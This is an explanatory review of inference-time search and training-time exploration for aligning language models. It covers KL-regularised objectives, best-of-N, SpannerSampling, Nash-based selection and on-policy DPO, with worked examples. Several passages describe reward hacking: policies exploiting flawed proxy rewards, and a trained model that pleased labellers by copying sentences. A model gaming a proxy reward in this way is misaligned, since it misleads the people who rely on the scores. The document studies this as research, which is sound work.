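# Inference-time search and training-time exploration for aligning language models

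## Two ways to get better responses from a language model

A language model takes a piece of text, the prompt, and produces another, the response. It assigns a probability to every possible response and draws one at random, so entering the same prompt ten times usually produces ten different responses, some better than others. Alignment, in the narrow sense used here, means making the user more likely to receive one of the better responses.

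One way to get better responses from a language model is to leave the model as it is, draw many responses, score some or all of them, and return a good one. This is called inference-time search ("inference" means running a finished model). The other way is to change the model's weights, the numbers that determine its probabilities, so that good responses become likely on the first draw. Ordinary training of this kind learns from whatever the model happens to produce, while training-time exploration adds a loss or a bonus that pushes the model towards new and informative responses. The two approaches are often combined in practice. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) point out in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that the simplest kind of search is widely used inside the training pipelines of frontier models. The distinction is still useful because the two approaches require different resources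 and fail in different ways.

### Policies, rewards and distance

The theory takes its terms from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trying things and receiving scores. A language model is called a policy, written π, and π(y|x) is the probability that it gives response y to prompt x. Both approaches use a policy called the reference model, π_ref, which has usually been pre-trained on a large amount of text and often fine-tuned on example answers. Search samples responses from π_ref, and training starts from it.

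The reward is a number for the quality of a response, and there are two kinds. The true reward r*(x,y) measures the quality we care about, such as whether people prefer the response or whether a proof checker accepts it. When that is impractical to measure, we use a proxy reward r̂(x,y), usually the output of a reward model, which is a second network trained to predict human judgements. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues built an early reward model at OpenAI in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019). Labellers picked the best of four continuations of a text, a network learned to predict their picks, and the researchers then trained a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2 to write continuations that this network scored highly.

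Even the labellers' choices were an imperfect measure of quality. On two summarisation datasets, they preferred the trained model's summaries to human-written ones 96 per cent and 84 per cent of the time, respectively, although the model mostly copied whole sentences from the source. Copying is quick to check, and Ziegler and colleagues concluded that what the labellers evaluated did not match the quality the researchers wanted.

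The KL divergence of π from π_ref measures how far the policy π is from the reference model. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over responses drawn from π. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π puts more probability on responses that are rare under π_ref. For example, if π always gives the same response, and π_ref gives that response with probability 1/2,000, the divergence is log 2,000, or about 7.6 in natural logarithms.

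### The objective and its solution

Pushing the reward up with no other restraint tends to go badly. Ziegler and colleagues expected a model trained only to please a sentiment classifier to produce incoherent text, so they subtracted a penalty for moving away from the original model. That gives the standard objective, expected reward minus β times KL:

J_β(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

The expectation is over responses drawn from π, and β is a positive number that the designer chooses. According to *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023), the penalty keeps the policy among responses on which the reward model is accurate and stops it from collapsing onto a handful of high-scoring answers. The designer can instead maximise reward subject to a cap on the divergence. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (Monteiro Paes, Mackraz and colleagues,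 2026) notes that the two versions are equivalent, so varying β gives the best reward available under each cap. The formula applies regardless of the source of the reward, including human preferences and automatic correctness checks, according to *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026).

The objective has an exact solution:

π_β(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

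This is the tilted distribution, which multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by an exponential in the reward and divides by a constant Z(x) so that the probabilities sum to one. *Connections between reinforcement learning with feedback, test-time scaling, and diffusion guidance* (Jiao, Chen and Li, 2025) derives it by writing out the KL divergence inside the objective and combining the terms under one logarithm. The objective then equals β log Z(x) minus β times the divergence of π from π_β. The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero exactly when π equals π_β, so any other policy falls short of the optimum by β times its divergence from the tilted distribution.

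A toy case shows what β does. Suppose a prompt has one right response, with reward 1, and every other response has reward 0. Let the reference model give the right response with probability 1/2,000. The formula then yields:

| β | Probability of the right response | Ratio to its reference probability | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14% | 2.7 | 0.0005 |
| 0.2 | 6.9% | 138 | 0.27 |
| 0.1316 | 50% | 1,000 | 3.1 |
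| 0.1 | 92% | 1,834 | 6.7 |
| 0.05 | over 99.99% | 2,000 | 7.6 |

As β shrinks, the policy moves from nearly matching the reference model to putting nearly all its probability on the highest-scoring response. The change is abrupt because the reward sits inside an exponential. At β = 0.1316, a policy that always gives the right response gets a reward of 1 and a penalty of about 1, for a net score of about 0, while the half-and-half policy scores 0.09. This ranking looks perverse if the reward is certain, in which case one would choose a smaller β. The penalty makes more sense when r is a proxy for the true reward. Monteiro Paes and colleagues prove that the gap between optimising the true reward and optimising a proxy grows exponentially with the proxy's error and with 1/β.

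The formula for the best policy is hard to use directly because Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, and even estimating it takes a lot of computation, according to Rafailov and colleagues. Their method, DPO, avoids computing Z(x) by comparing pairs of responses to the same prompt. Under the tilted distribution, the difference in reward between the two responses equals β times the difference in their values of log(π_β/π_ref), because Z(x) cancels. DPO can therefore train a model directly on pairs of preferred and rejected responses, without a separate reward model.

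The other way around the difficulty is to sample from π_ref and reweight the samples. Ziegler and colleagues did this to check their training, using a known sentiment reward and a 124-million-parameter model. They drew a large number of continuations from the fixed model and weighted each by exp(r/β) to estimate the best reward available at each divergence. Their trained policy was well short of that estimate after 2 million training continuations, but closed most of the gap with more. Training continued to find higher rewards at larger divergences, where the sampling estimate required too much computation. Sampling from a fixed model can therefore be practical when the target is close to that model and impractical when it is further away, so how far away the good responses lie is a recurring question in the subject.

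### Best-of-N and the training loop

Best-of-N is the plainest search procedure:

1. Draw N responses to the prompt from π_ref, independently.
2. Score each one with the proxy reward.
3. Return the response with the highest score.

The reward model is used here to rerank responses, not as a training objective (*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2026), so the procedure works on almost any model that can be sampled. In the toy case, with a scorer that makes no mistakes, 1,000 draws contain the right response 39 per cent of the time and 10,000 draws contain it 99 per cent of the time. Each new prompt requires the same number of draws again.

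Raising N has roughly the same effect as lowering β. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) compared best-of-N with PPO, a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm, and found that labellers judged the two about equally good at the same average reward, although the PPO policy had moved further from its starting point in KL divergence. Both methods can lead to reward hacking, in which the proxy reward rises while the true reward stalls or falls. With best-of-N, a larger N raises the chance of finding a response that the scorer overrates.

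Training replaces the one-off selection with a loop. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, describe the usual version, which runs as follows:

1. Sample a batch of responses to each prompt from the current policy.
2. Obtain a reward for each response from a verifier or reward model.
3. Update the weights so that the better responses become more likely, then return to step 1 with the new policy.

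GRPO, another common algorithm, scores each response relative to the others in its batch by subtracting the batch's average reward and dividing by the spread. If every response in the batch fails, all the rewards equal the average and give the update no direction. In the toy case, with batches of eight, that happens about 249 times in 250. Tuyls and colleagues conclude more generally that PPO and GRPO make no progress when the starting model almost never produces a rewarded response. The weakness is passive exploration, which means scoring whatever the current policy produces. Active exploration means looking for the responses whose scores would teach the model the most.

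In practice, training algorithms optimise approximations to the objective, and some developers drop the penalty altogether. *Magistral* (2025), Mistral's account of its reasoning models, gives two reasons for doing so: under GRPO the policy drifts a long way even with the penalty, and keeping a copy of the reference model to measure the drift wastes computation. *Learning When to Think* (2026) sets β to zero because its base model rarely answers quickly or stops reasoning early, and a penalty tied to that model would hinder learning to do so.

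However, in *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), GRPO without a penalty collapsed when the reward was sparse and came only at the end, and its errors rose over training. But those runs started from scratch and measured drift from a recent snapshot of the policy, so they are stronger evidence for having some anchor than for anchoring to π_ref. Theorems that assume a fixed positive β describe the target of such recipes only loosely.

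### Coverage

The toy case turned on how rare the right response was under the reference model. The general measure of this is the worst-case coverage coefficient, as defined by Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?*. Let π* be the policy we want, for instance the tilted distribution under the true reward. The coefficient is the largest value, over all prompts and responses, of

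π*(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)

If the wanted policy gives a response probability 1/2 and the reference model gives it 1/2,000, the ratio is 1,000. Counterintuitively, a large coefficient means poor coverage. Foster and colleagues informally read the coefficient as the number of responses one must draw from π_ref before one with a high reward appears by chance. This is only an order-of-magnitude estimate. In the example, the right response takes 2,000 draws on average to appear, twice the ratio, because the wanted policy itself gives it only half the time.

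For the tilted distribution, the coefficient is at most exp(R_max/β), where R_max is the largest possible reward. With rewards up to 1 and β = 0.1, this bound is about 22,000. A particular model's coefficient can be far below the bound. If the reference model already gives good responses fairly often, the coefficient is small however low β is, because no ratio can exceed one over the reference probability.

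Because the coefficient is a maximum, a single response that π* rarely gives can make it large. Suppose π* gives some response probability 1/1,000, the reference model gives it one in a million, and the two policies otherwise agree up to rescaling. The worst-case coefficient is again 1,000. Huang and colleagues also use an average-case version, the mean of the ratio over responses drawn from π*, which is about 2 here. In the earlier example, the average is about 500 if the rest of the probability is spread as in the reference model. Some guarantees require the maximum to be small, while others require only the average to be small, which can be a much weaker condition for a given model.

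### Three costs

Comparisons between search and training come down to what each of them spends.

Reward queries are requests for a score or label on a response. They are often the scarcest resource when the score comes from a person or a slow formal check. Sampling queries are responses drawn from a model during learning, and in the theory their number represents the amount of computation. For example, Ziegler and colleagues collected at most 60,000 human labels for a summarisation model and sampled about 2 million responses to train it.

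The third resource, computation per answer, is used after deployment. A trained policy answers with a single draw, while best-of-N needs N draws and N scores for every answer, so at N = 1,000 a million answers take a billion samples. However, some learning methods also produce policies that need many draws per answer. The policy learned by SpannerSampling, the search-based algorithm of Foster and colleagues, produces each answer by sampling from the reference model and discarding most of the draws. The number of draws per answer grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient.

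Using more of one resource can often reduce the need for another. Tuyls and colleagues study a procedure that draws a large pool of responses from a fixed model, uses the model's internal representations to select a small and varied subset, and sends only that subset to the verifier. This saves reward queries but, as they acknowledge, not computation. The tradeoff makes sense when the verifier is an expert annotator, but not when it is a script that runs in a millisecond.

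### Choosing what to score and choosing what to return

The phrase "inference-time" covers two problems that are easy to confuse, partly because they share the same techniques and some of the same researchers.

In one setting, the reward is still being learned and each score takes effort to obtain, so search is used to find responses worth scoring. Foster and colleagues work in this setting. Their learner can query the reward of any response it has sampled. These rewards may be noisy but are correct on average, so each one gives new information about r*, which the learner can use to choose its next query. The choice of responses can matter in practice. On their two summarisation datasets, Ziegler and colleagues found that labellers preferred a model whose reward data kept coming from the current policy over one whose data came only from the original model, 64 and 65 per cent of the time.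 On a simpler sentiment task, the source of the data made no difference.

In the other problem, the proxy reward r̂ is already fixed, and the algorithm must choose which response to return to the user. Huang and colleagues study this setting. Their algorithm can query r̂ any number of times, but r̂ has some average error, and the algorithm gets no further information about r*. Querying the same response again returns the same value, so repetition can't correct an error. Huang and colleagues measure success by regret, which here is the gap in true reward between a chosen comparison policy and the algorithm's output. Foster and colleagues also use regret, but for the objective that includes the KL penalty.

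The two problems call for opposite approaches to uncertainty. When a response looks promising but its quality is unknown, a learner deciding what to score has reason to try it, because the score will help show how good it is and a bad response uses only one query. This approach is called optimism. A system deciding what to return gets no such score, and if the proxy is wrong, the user gets the bad response. The safer approach in that case is pessimism, which means avoiding responses whose reward is uncertain.

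So results about one problem may not hold for the other. Best-of-N can be unsafe to run against a flawed reward model even if search provably finds informative responses with few labels. If an experiment shows best-of-N exploiting a flawed reward model, that isn't a reason to avoid using search to decide what people should label.

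## The case for searching with a fixed reference model

When samples are easy to draw but scores are scarce, a learner can draw many responses, use computation to identify the informative ones, and request scores only for those. Foster and colleagues' SpannerSampling algorithm does this, and they prove that the number of scores it needs does not depend on how rare good responses are under the reference model.

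Ordinary online training lacks that protection because it needs a score for every response it samples. Online DPO, for example, repeatedly refits a policy and scores two new responses from it. Foster and colleagues cite a worst-case lower bound on the number of scores this takes, which is on the order of the coverage coefficient.

A learner that discards most of its samples without scoring them doesn't know which ones are good. But if it has a measure of similarity, it can check whether a response resembles those it already has scores for.

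### Linear rewards and a fixed sampler

Foster and colleagues describe each prompt and response by a list of d numbers, the feature vector φ(x,y). In a language model, these might be activations from the last layer of the network. The policies under consideration all have the form

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(⟨θ, φ(x,y)⟩ / β)

Here θ is a list of d weights, ⟨θ, φ(x,y)⟩ is the sum of the features multiplied by those weights, and ∝ means "proportional to". This is the linear softmax model, which is the tilted distribution with the weighted sum in place of the reward.

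The main assumption is that the best policy has this form. It follows that, for some unknown θ*, the true rewards of any two responses to the same prompt satisfy

r*(x,y) − r*(x,y′) = ⟨θ*, φ(x,y) − φ(x,y′)⟩

Learning the reward therefore requires estimating only d numbers, even though the set of possible responses is vast. Two responses with nearly the same features have nearly the same reward, so scoring one helps estimate the reward of the other. The algorithm works with pairs of responses because, as in DPO, only differences in reward affect the policy.

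The learner can access the language model only through what Foster and colleagues call a weak sampling oracle. The learner submits a prompt and receives one response drawn from π_ref, along with that response's features. A strong oracle would also supply samples from π_θ for any θ the learner chose.

The difference matters because language models generate one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Reweighting whole responses by an exponential generally produces a distribution that no model of the same simple form can generate token by token, so sampling from π_θ can be hard even when sampling from π_ref is easy. SpannerSampling needs only the weak oracle, so it never has to run any model except the original one. It learns only an estimate of θ*.

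### Choosing which pairs to score

The first phase of the algorithm builds a small collection of scored pairs, which Foster and colleagues call a spanner because its feature differences span the directions that matter. For each prompt, the learner proceeds as follows:

1. Draw two responses, y₁ and y₂, from π_ref.
2. Compute the difference in their features, v = φ(x,y₁) − φ(x,y₂).
3. Measure how new this difference is by computing √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v). The matrix Σ starts as λ times the identity matrix, with λ a small positive number, and grows by vvᵀ for every pair the learner scores.
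4. If the result is above a threshold ν, request scores for both responses, update Σ and go to the next prompt. Otherwise discard the pair and draw another, up to a fixed number of attempts.

The quantity in step 3, called novelty here, is the norm of v under the inverse of Σ. The matrix Σ is large in directions where the learner already has many scored pairs, so its inverse is small there and a new pair in such a direction has low novelty. This measure comes from linear regression, where a constant times the novelty bounds the error in the predicted reward difference.

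Suppose there are two features, λ is 0.01 and the threshold is 0.5. The learner keeps drawing pairs whose feature difference is (1, 0):

| Encounter with (1, 0) | Novelty | Does the learner request scores? |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10 | Yes |
| Second | 0.995 | Yes |
| Third | 0.705 | Yes |
| Fourth | 0.576 | Yes |
| Fifth | 0.499 | No |

After four scored pairs, the learner skips every further pair in this direction. A first pair with difference (0, 1) still has a novelty of 10, because Σ has grown only along the other axis. Once the learner has scored four pairs there too, Σ equals 4.01 times the identity, and a difference of length 1 in any direction has a novelty of 0.499. This is below the threshold, so after these eight pairs the learner scores no more of that length, however many it draws. Halving the threshold to 0.25 would make it score sixteen pairs per axis instead of four.

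The same thing happens in general, because of how the determinant of Σ grows. Each scored pair multiplies the determinant by one plus the square of the pair's novelty, a factor of at least 1.25 in the example. But the feature differences have limited length, so the determinant can grow only polynomially in the number of scored pairs. Repeated multiplication by 1.25 eventually exceeds any polynomial, so the scoring has to stop. In the two-feature example, this cruder argument shows that the learner can score at most 73 pairs of length 1, whatever their order and direction.

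More sampling still helps, because it makes the filter less likely to miss a direction that matters. Foster and colleagues bound the chance that a response from the best policy, paired with a draw from π_ref, still has novelty above the threshold after this phase. The bound is the sum of two terms. The first shrinks as the number of prompts grows, and the second is roughly the coverage coefficient divided by the number of pairs drawn per prompt. With a coefficient of 1,000, drawing 100,000 pairs per prompt reduces the second term to about 1 per cent without using any more scores.

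The filter selects responses for novelty regardless of quality, so the learner will score even a bizarre response that no one would want if it is novel enough. This is tolerable because responses can be new in only a limited number of directions.

### From scores to a policy

In the second phase, the learner alternates between estimating the reward and testing the resulting policy. Each round has four steps:

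1. Fit θ to all the scored pairs by least squares, which means choosing the weights whose predicted differences in reward have the smallest total squared error.
2. Take a new prompt, draw a comparison response y₂ from π_ref and request its score.
3. Use θ to predict how much better each possible response y is than y₂, but replace the prediction with zero wherever the pair's novelty under the first-phase Σ is above ν.
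4. Draw y₁ from the reference model reweighted by exp(prediction/β), request its score and add the pair to the data.

The final policy is one of the policies from these rounds, picked at random.

Step 3 is the truncation, which Foster and colleagues believe is new. Suppose β is 0.1 and the fitted weights wrongly predict that an unfamiliar response is 0.8 better than y₂. Without truncation, this error would multiply the response's probability by exp(8), or almost 3,000, before normalisation. Truncation reduces that factor to exp(0), or 1, so the response keeps its ordinary weight. The rule treats a response of unknown quality as equal to the comparison response, which is more cautious than optimism but less severe than rejecting the unknown response.

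Foster and colleagues set ν low enough that, with high probability, the predicted difference for familiar responses is off by at most β. The exponential weight is then wrong by a factor of at most e, about 2.7. The first phase makes it unlikely that truncation hides a good response in an unfamiliar direction.

Truncation also limits how many samples the learner needs. A badly fitted θ can favour responses that are far rarer under π_ref than any the best policy would favour, and a learner that can sample only from π_ref would then need a very large number of samples to find one. With truncation, for most prompts and comparison responses, the reweighted policy's probability for any response is at most about 15 times the coverage coefficient times that response's probability under π_ref.

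This limit makes rejection sampling possible in step 4. The learner draws a large batch of responses from π_ref and averages their exponential weights to estimate the normalising constant. It then draws responses one at a time and keeps each with probability proportional to its weight. The first response it keeps follows the reweighted distribution, apart from a small chance of failure.

The number of draws can be very large. With a coverage coefficient of 1,000 and 1,000 rounds of learning, the settings in the pseudocode imply about 2 million draws to estimate the constant and about 59,000 more, on average, before the learner accepts a response. Every answer from the finished policy takes about as many. In the earlier toy case, which had a similar coefficient, best-of-N found the right response 99 per cent of the time with 10,000 draws. The settings come from a proof, and a practical version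 would presumably use smaller ones. The pseudocode also takes the coverage coefficient as an input. For a real model, the designer would have to guess it or use its upper limit, exp(R_max/β), where R_max is the largest possible reward.

### How many scores and samples it takes

Theorem 3.1 of the paper gives the number of queries that SpannerSampling needs to come within ε of the best value of the KL-penalised objective, with probability at least 1 − δ. Leaving out constants and less important logarithms, the bounds are:

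reward queries ≈ (R_max²/β) · d² · log²(1/δ) / min(ε, β)

sampling queries ≈ C_cov · (R_max²/β²) · (reward queries)²

The bound on samples depends on C_cov, the coverage coefficient of the best policy, but the bound on scores and the number of prompts do not. If good responses become a hundred times rarer, the learner needs a hundred times as many samples but the same number of scores. Foster and colleagues also prove that any algorithm in their framework whose sampling does not depend on coverage must score a large fraction of all possible responses.

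When the error ε is small, the number of scores grows in proportion to 1/ε, compared with 1/ε² in most earlier work on active exploration. Halving the error therefore doubles the number of scores instead of quadrupling it. The improvement comes from the KL penalty, which curves the objective enough that a small mistake in the estimated reward lowers the final value only in proportion to the square of the mistake.

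If we set d = 10, R_max = 1 and ε = 0.05, and also drop the factor for δ, the formula gives 20,000 scores at β = 0.1. The coverage coefficient is then at most about 22,000, so the lower bound for online DPO is at most about that size, and the theorem shows no clear advantage for filtering. At β = 0.05, the formula gives 40,000 scores, while the coefficient can be as large as 485 million. The case for filtering is therefore strong when the desired policy is very far from the reference model, but weak when it is moderately close.

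The bounds also cast doubt on the premise that sampling takes little compute. At β = 0.1, with a coefficient of 1,000, the second formula gives 40 trillion samples. The bound on scores grows with d², so it exceeds 3 billion with 4,096 features, a plausible width for a network's last layer. These are upper bounds, and an actual run might need far fewer samples and scores. The theorem is therefore better evidence about which computational requirements depend on coverage than about how large they would be in practice.

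### What the guarantee leaves out

The features have to be fixed in advance, and the reward has to be linear in them. If two proofs are identical except for one wrong sign and their features are almost the same, the filter will treat the pair as familiar and skip it, and the linear model will predict nearly equal rewards, although only one proof is valid. Foster and colleagues see some evidence that post-training of deep networks behaves roughly like adjusting weights on fixed features. But they write that the extension to realistic models such as transformers is unclear, and they expect the definition of the spanner would have to change. Even within linear models, giving each token position its own weights multiplies the bound on scores by the square of the response length.

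The scores also have to be right on average. If a reward model overrates confident-sounding answers, repeated queries only narrow the learner's estimate around the wrong reward, and the algorithm will find the policy that best exploits it. The theorem therefore does not protect against reward hacking. Its assumption is much more realistic for a reliable proof checker than for a learned reward model, with human judgement somewhere in between.

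People often label responses by comparing two of them instead of giving each a number. Only the algorithm's fitting step has to change to use these comparisons, but the bound on the number of labels then grows by a factor of exp(R_max). In the usual model of preferences, if R_max = 5, people pick the best response over the worst more than 99 per cent of the time, and the factor is about 148. When preferences are that clear, most comparisons have a predictable outcome, so each provides little information.

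The paper has no experiments, and nobody appears to have published a large-scale test of SpannerSampling. The closest method is the selection procedure of Tuyls and colleagues, which applies the same measure of novelty to a language model's hidden states and gets more correct answers per verifier call. It does not fit a reward or use truncation and rejection sampling, so the results support filtering by novelty but do not test the rest of SpannerSampling.

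### Learning to compare samples

SpannerSampling chooses which responses to score. *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards* (Hanneke, Wang and Xu, 2026) studies when a simpler way of collecting labels is enough for choosing a good answer later. The learner receives m training prompts, each with k responses drawn from π_ref, and every response is labelled good or bad. For a new prompt, it receives k unlabelled draws and has to pick a good one. For each prompt, the reference model must give a good response with probability at least γ.

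Hanneke and colleagues construct cases in which it is a mistake to learn the reward function from the labels and then return the response with the highest predicted reward. In one of them, every prompt has two possible responses, A and B. A is always good, while B is good on some prompts and bad on others, with no pattern. The reward function cannot be learned, because labels on old prompts give no information about B on a new one. Choosing well is still easy, because a learner that returns A if A is among its samples and B otherwise will succeed whenever the samples include a good response. A learner that fits a good-or-bad reward function to the data might rate both responses as good on every new prompt, and an unlucky tie-break would then return B each time.

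Caution doesn't always solve the problem, because a pessimistic rule can reject good responses. Such a rule accepts a response only if every reward function consistent with the data rates it as good. Suppose response A is good on every prompt except one, where B is good instead, and the learner doesn't know which prompt is the exception. On a new prompt, the rule rejects A because the prompt might be the exception, and rejects B because it might not be. A learner that chooses A by default can be wrong on only one prompt, and if that prompt is common, the learner will see it in the training data.

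In both examples, the learner doesn't need to know how good each response is, as long as it can identify the good one when exactly one of two responses is good. Hanneke and colleagues measure the difficulty of this task by the alignment dimension of the set of possible reward functions. This is the largest number of response pairs for which the set allows every combination of winners, with the winner good and the loser bad in each pair. It is zero in the first example, since A never loses to B, and one in the second. Their main theorem is that learning to select is possible if and only if this dimension is finite.

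The proof uses a tournament. During training, the learner picks two responses at random for each prompt, throws the pair away if both are good or both are bad, and trains a comparator on the remaining pairs. For a new prompt, it does the following:

1. Draw k responses from π_ref.
2. Run the comparator on every pair and give the winner one point.
3. Return a response with the most points.

If the comparator is right about every pair of one good and one bad response, the tournament picks a good response whenever the samples include one. Suppose 4 of 37 samples are good. Each good response beats all 33 bad ones, so it scores at least 33 points. A bad response loses to all 4 good ones and can beat at most the other 32 bad ones, so it scores at most 32. Mistakes between two good responses or two bad ones can't make a bad response win.

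The learner needs k to be about (1/γ) · log(2/ε), where ε is the permitted failure rate. With γ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, that is 37 samples. It also needs about (k²/ε) · (d + log(1/δ)) training prompts, where d is now the alignment dimension. For d = 10 and δ = 0.05, this is about 356,000 prompts, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors. The number is large because 37 samples make 666 pairs, and the proof requires the comparator to be right on all the pairs that matter at once. The permitted error rate on each pair is therefore less than 4 in 100,000. A larger search has more pairs to get wrong, so it needs a more accurate comparator, and the required training data grows with the square of k.

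This guarantee adds to the case for search because it covers the whole path from labels to the final choice, whereas most theories of selection start from a reward model with some given error. It assumes that the labels are correct and either good or bad, and that the true reward function belongs to the set the learner considers. Hanneke and colleagues prove their result against learning a reward first only for learned rewards that take the values zero and one, and they leave open whether a real-valued reward could succeed by ranking the responses. Practical reward models are real-valued, so the result is not evidence that they fail.

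### How close search comes to fine-tuning

Search also has a practical advantage that does not depend on these theories. Outsiders cannot access the weights of many leading models, but they can still sample the models' responses and choose among them. *Inference-Time Nash Alignment* (Hosseini, Mandal and Zhang, 2026) develops two methods for this situation and compares them with fine-tuned models. The methods need only the text of the responses, whereas SpannerSampling also needs features.

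Hosseini and colleagues also drop the assumption that each response has a reward. Imagine three equally large groups of people ranking three responses from best to worst. The first group ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Two-thirds of the people prefer A to B, two-thirds B to C, and two-thirds C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these preferences. The researchers instead look for a Nash equilibrium, a policy that no other policy beats more than half the time. In the example, that policy picks each response with probability 1/3.

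Best-of-Nash draws N responses and uses a preference model to estimate, for every pair, the chance that a person would prefer one to the other. It then solves a linear program to find the equilibrium mixture of the N candidates and samples its answer from that mixture. Nash Mirror Descent approximates the same equilibrium by starting with all candidates equally likely and repeatedly raising the probabilities of those that do well against the current mixture. It takes less time once the comparisons are available, but both methods need all N(N − 1)/2 of them.

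The main experiments use an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model that others had fine-tuned on example answers, an 8-billion-parameter preference model and 64 samples per prompt. Another language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, judged each answer against a reference answer from the dataset, once in each order. If the two verdicts disagreed, the comparison counted as a draw. The table gives the win rate, with each draw counted as half a win. Its last column shows results for Borda best-of-N, a simpler rule that returns the candidate with the highest average chance of beating the others.

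| Dataset | One draw | Best-of-Nash | Nash Mirror Descent | Borda best-of-N |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TLDR (summarisation) | 62.9% | 73.5% | 73.1% | 72.5% |
| HelpSteer2 (helpfulness) | 44.1% | 68.8% | 67.8% | 67.9% |
| UltraFeedback (instructions) | 23.9% | 48.8% | 46.7% | 45.7% |

The three selection methods beat a single draw by more than 10 percentage points on TLDR, and the two Nash methods beat it by about 23 to 25 points on the other datasets. The differences between the three methods are small, and most could be chance because each dataset contributed only 100 prompts. The methods also often choose the same response. Hosseini and colleagues found that one candidate beat every other in 73.8 per cent of the sets of 64 samples they checked, and all three methods return such a candidate when there is one. The benefit in these experiments comes mostly from searching with a good preference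 model, and the equilibrium calculation adds little.

On TLDR, Best-of-Nash improves steadily with the number of samples and, at 64, comes close to a version of the same Llama model fine-tuned with DPO. This is encouraging for search, but the comparison favors search because the DPO model was fine-tuned on the other two datasets. Hosseini and colleagues do not use it as a baseline on TLDR for that reason. A model trained on preferences about summaries might have done better.

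In another experiment, they did the fine-tuning themselves, training the small model Qwen3-0.6B on HelpSteer2 with Nash-MD, which also aims for a Nash equilibrium. This raised the win rate from 34.2 to 41.5 per cent. Searching with the model as it was before fine-tuning, using the same preference model, reached 50.5 per cent with Best-of-Nash and 52.0 per cent with Nash Mirror Descent. Search clearly did better here, but the fine-tuning made only one pass through the training data, and they reported only one group of settings. More thorough training might have narrowed the gap.

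They also compared Best-of-Nash with best-of-N, using a preference model and a reward model trained on the same HelpSteer2 pairs. With 128 samples, best-of-N raised the win rate from 47 to 64 per cent and Best-of-Nash raised it to 68. Best-of-N thus achieved about four-fifths of Best-of-Nash's improvement without comparing samples in pairs.

The theory behind the two methods does little to explain these results. It bounds the distance from equilibrium by a constant times the preference model's error times the "universal coverage", which is the largest average coverage coefficient of any policy. One possible policy always gives the response that is rarest under the reference model, so universal coverage equals one divided by the probability of that response. For a language model writing a paragraph, this number is so large that the bound exceeds the largest possible distance. The theorem also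 requires N to grow with universal coverage. If the preference model's error is 0.1, 64 samples are enough only for prompts with at most five possible responses. Hosseini and colleagues prove that no algorithm can do much better in the worst case, so the success at N = 64 must come from real prompts being much easier than the worst case.

Hosseini and colleagues acknowledge that search can only reweight responses the reference model can produce, and that fine-tuning is still necessary when good responses have negligible probability. Search with pairwise comparisons also takes a lot of compute per answer, with 2,016 calls to the preference model for 64 samples.

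## The case for exploring by training the policy

Training keeps its gains in the weights, while search has to start again for every prompt. Supporters of training also expect faster learning. As the policy improves, it gives better responses, so the next labels go to responses closer to the ones we want. A learner that samples only from the reference model doesn't get this benefit.

Xie, Foster and colleagues (2024) suggest in *Exploratory Preference Optimization* that a model that keeps proposing responses and learning from the verdicts might gradually exceed what people can do, because checking a proof or a program is often much easier than writing one. They see the number of labels this loop needs as a major barrier, and they propose active exploration to reduce that number.

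### How one batch of labels improves the next

Kim, Yun and colleagues (2026) argue in *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* that training gets much of its benefit without deliberate exploration. They analyse on-policy DPO, where the responses being compared come from the current policy. In each round, the learner collects a batch of these comparisons and fits a new policy to them with DPO.

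The analysis assumes the standard Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which response y₁ beats y₂ with probability σ(r*(x,y₁) − r*(x,y₂)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). A response whose reward is higher by 1 wins 73 per cent of the time.

Kim and colleagues use linear softmax policies and track the distance between the weights of the current policy and those of the best policy. After each batch, the squared distance is at most a constant times the coverage divided by the number of labels. Coverage compares how widely the features vary under the two policies, so it can be much smaller than the worst-case coefficient. At distance r, coverage is at most e²ʳ, so a policy closer to the best one also collects more useful data.

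Suppose that coverage equals this upper limit and that each batch leaves a squared distance of coverage divided by 1,000. Starting from a distance of 4, four batches give:

| Batch | Distance before | Coverage | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2,981 | 1.73 |
| 2 | 1.73 | 31.6 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.18 | 1.4 | 0.038 |
| 4 | 0.038 | 1.1 | 0.033 |

If all four batches came from the reference model, the same formula would give a final distance of 0.86.

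Kim and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, a learner with data only from the reference model needs about C/ε² labels to get within a distance ε of its target, where C is the initial coverage. On-policy DPO needs about the larger of C · ln(R/ε) and R²/ε², where R bounds the initial distance. With C = 10,000, R = 5 and ε = 0.1, and ignoring constants, the first learner needs a million labels and on-policy DPO needs about 39,000.

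The first batch still has to be about as large as C. The principle makes refining a policy more efficient once the data contain some sign of the good responses, but it does not make those responses easier to find.

In a summarisation experiment with Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, a reward model replaced human raters. On-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds, while DPO trained repeatedly on the data from round one soon levelled off and then got worse. This comparison does not test the label counts, because the on-policy run used five times as many labels, with new responses labelled in every round. In a second experiment, on general chat with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, three on-policy rounds raised the length-adjusted win rate on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark from 32.0 to 45.4 per cent. Three passes over fixed data reached 41.3 per cent, so most of the improvement did not depend on fresh samples.

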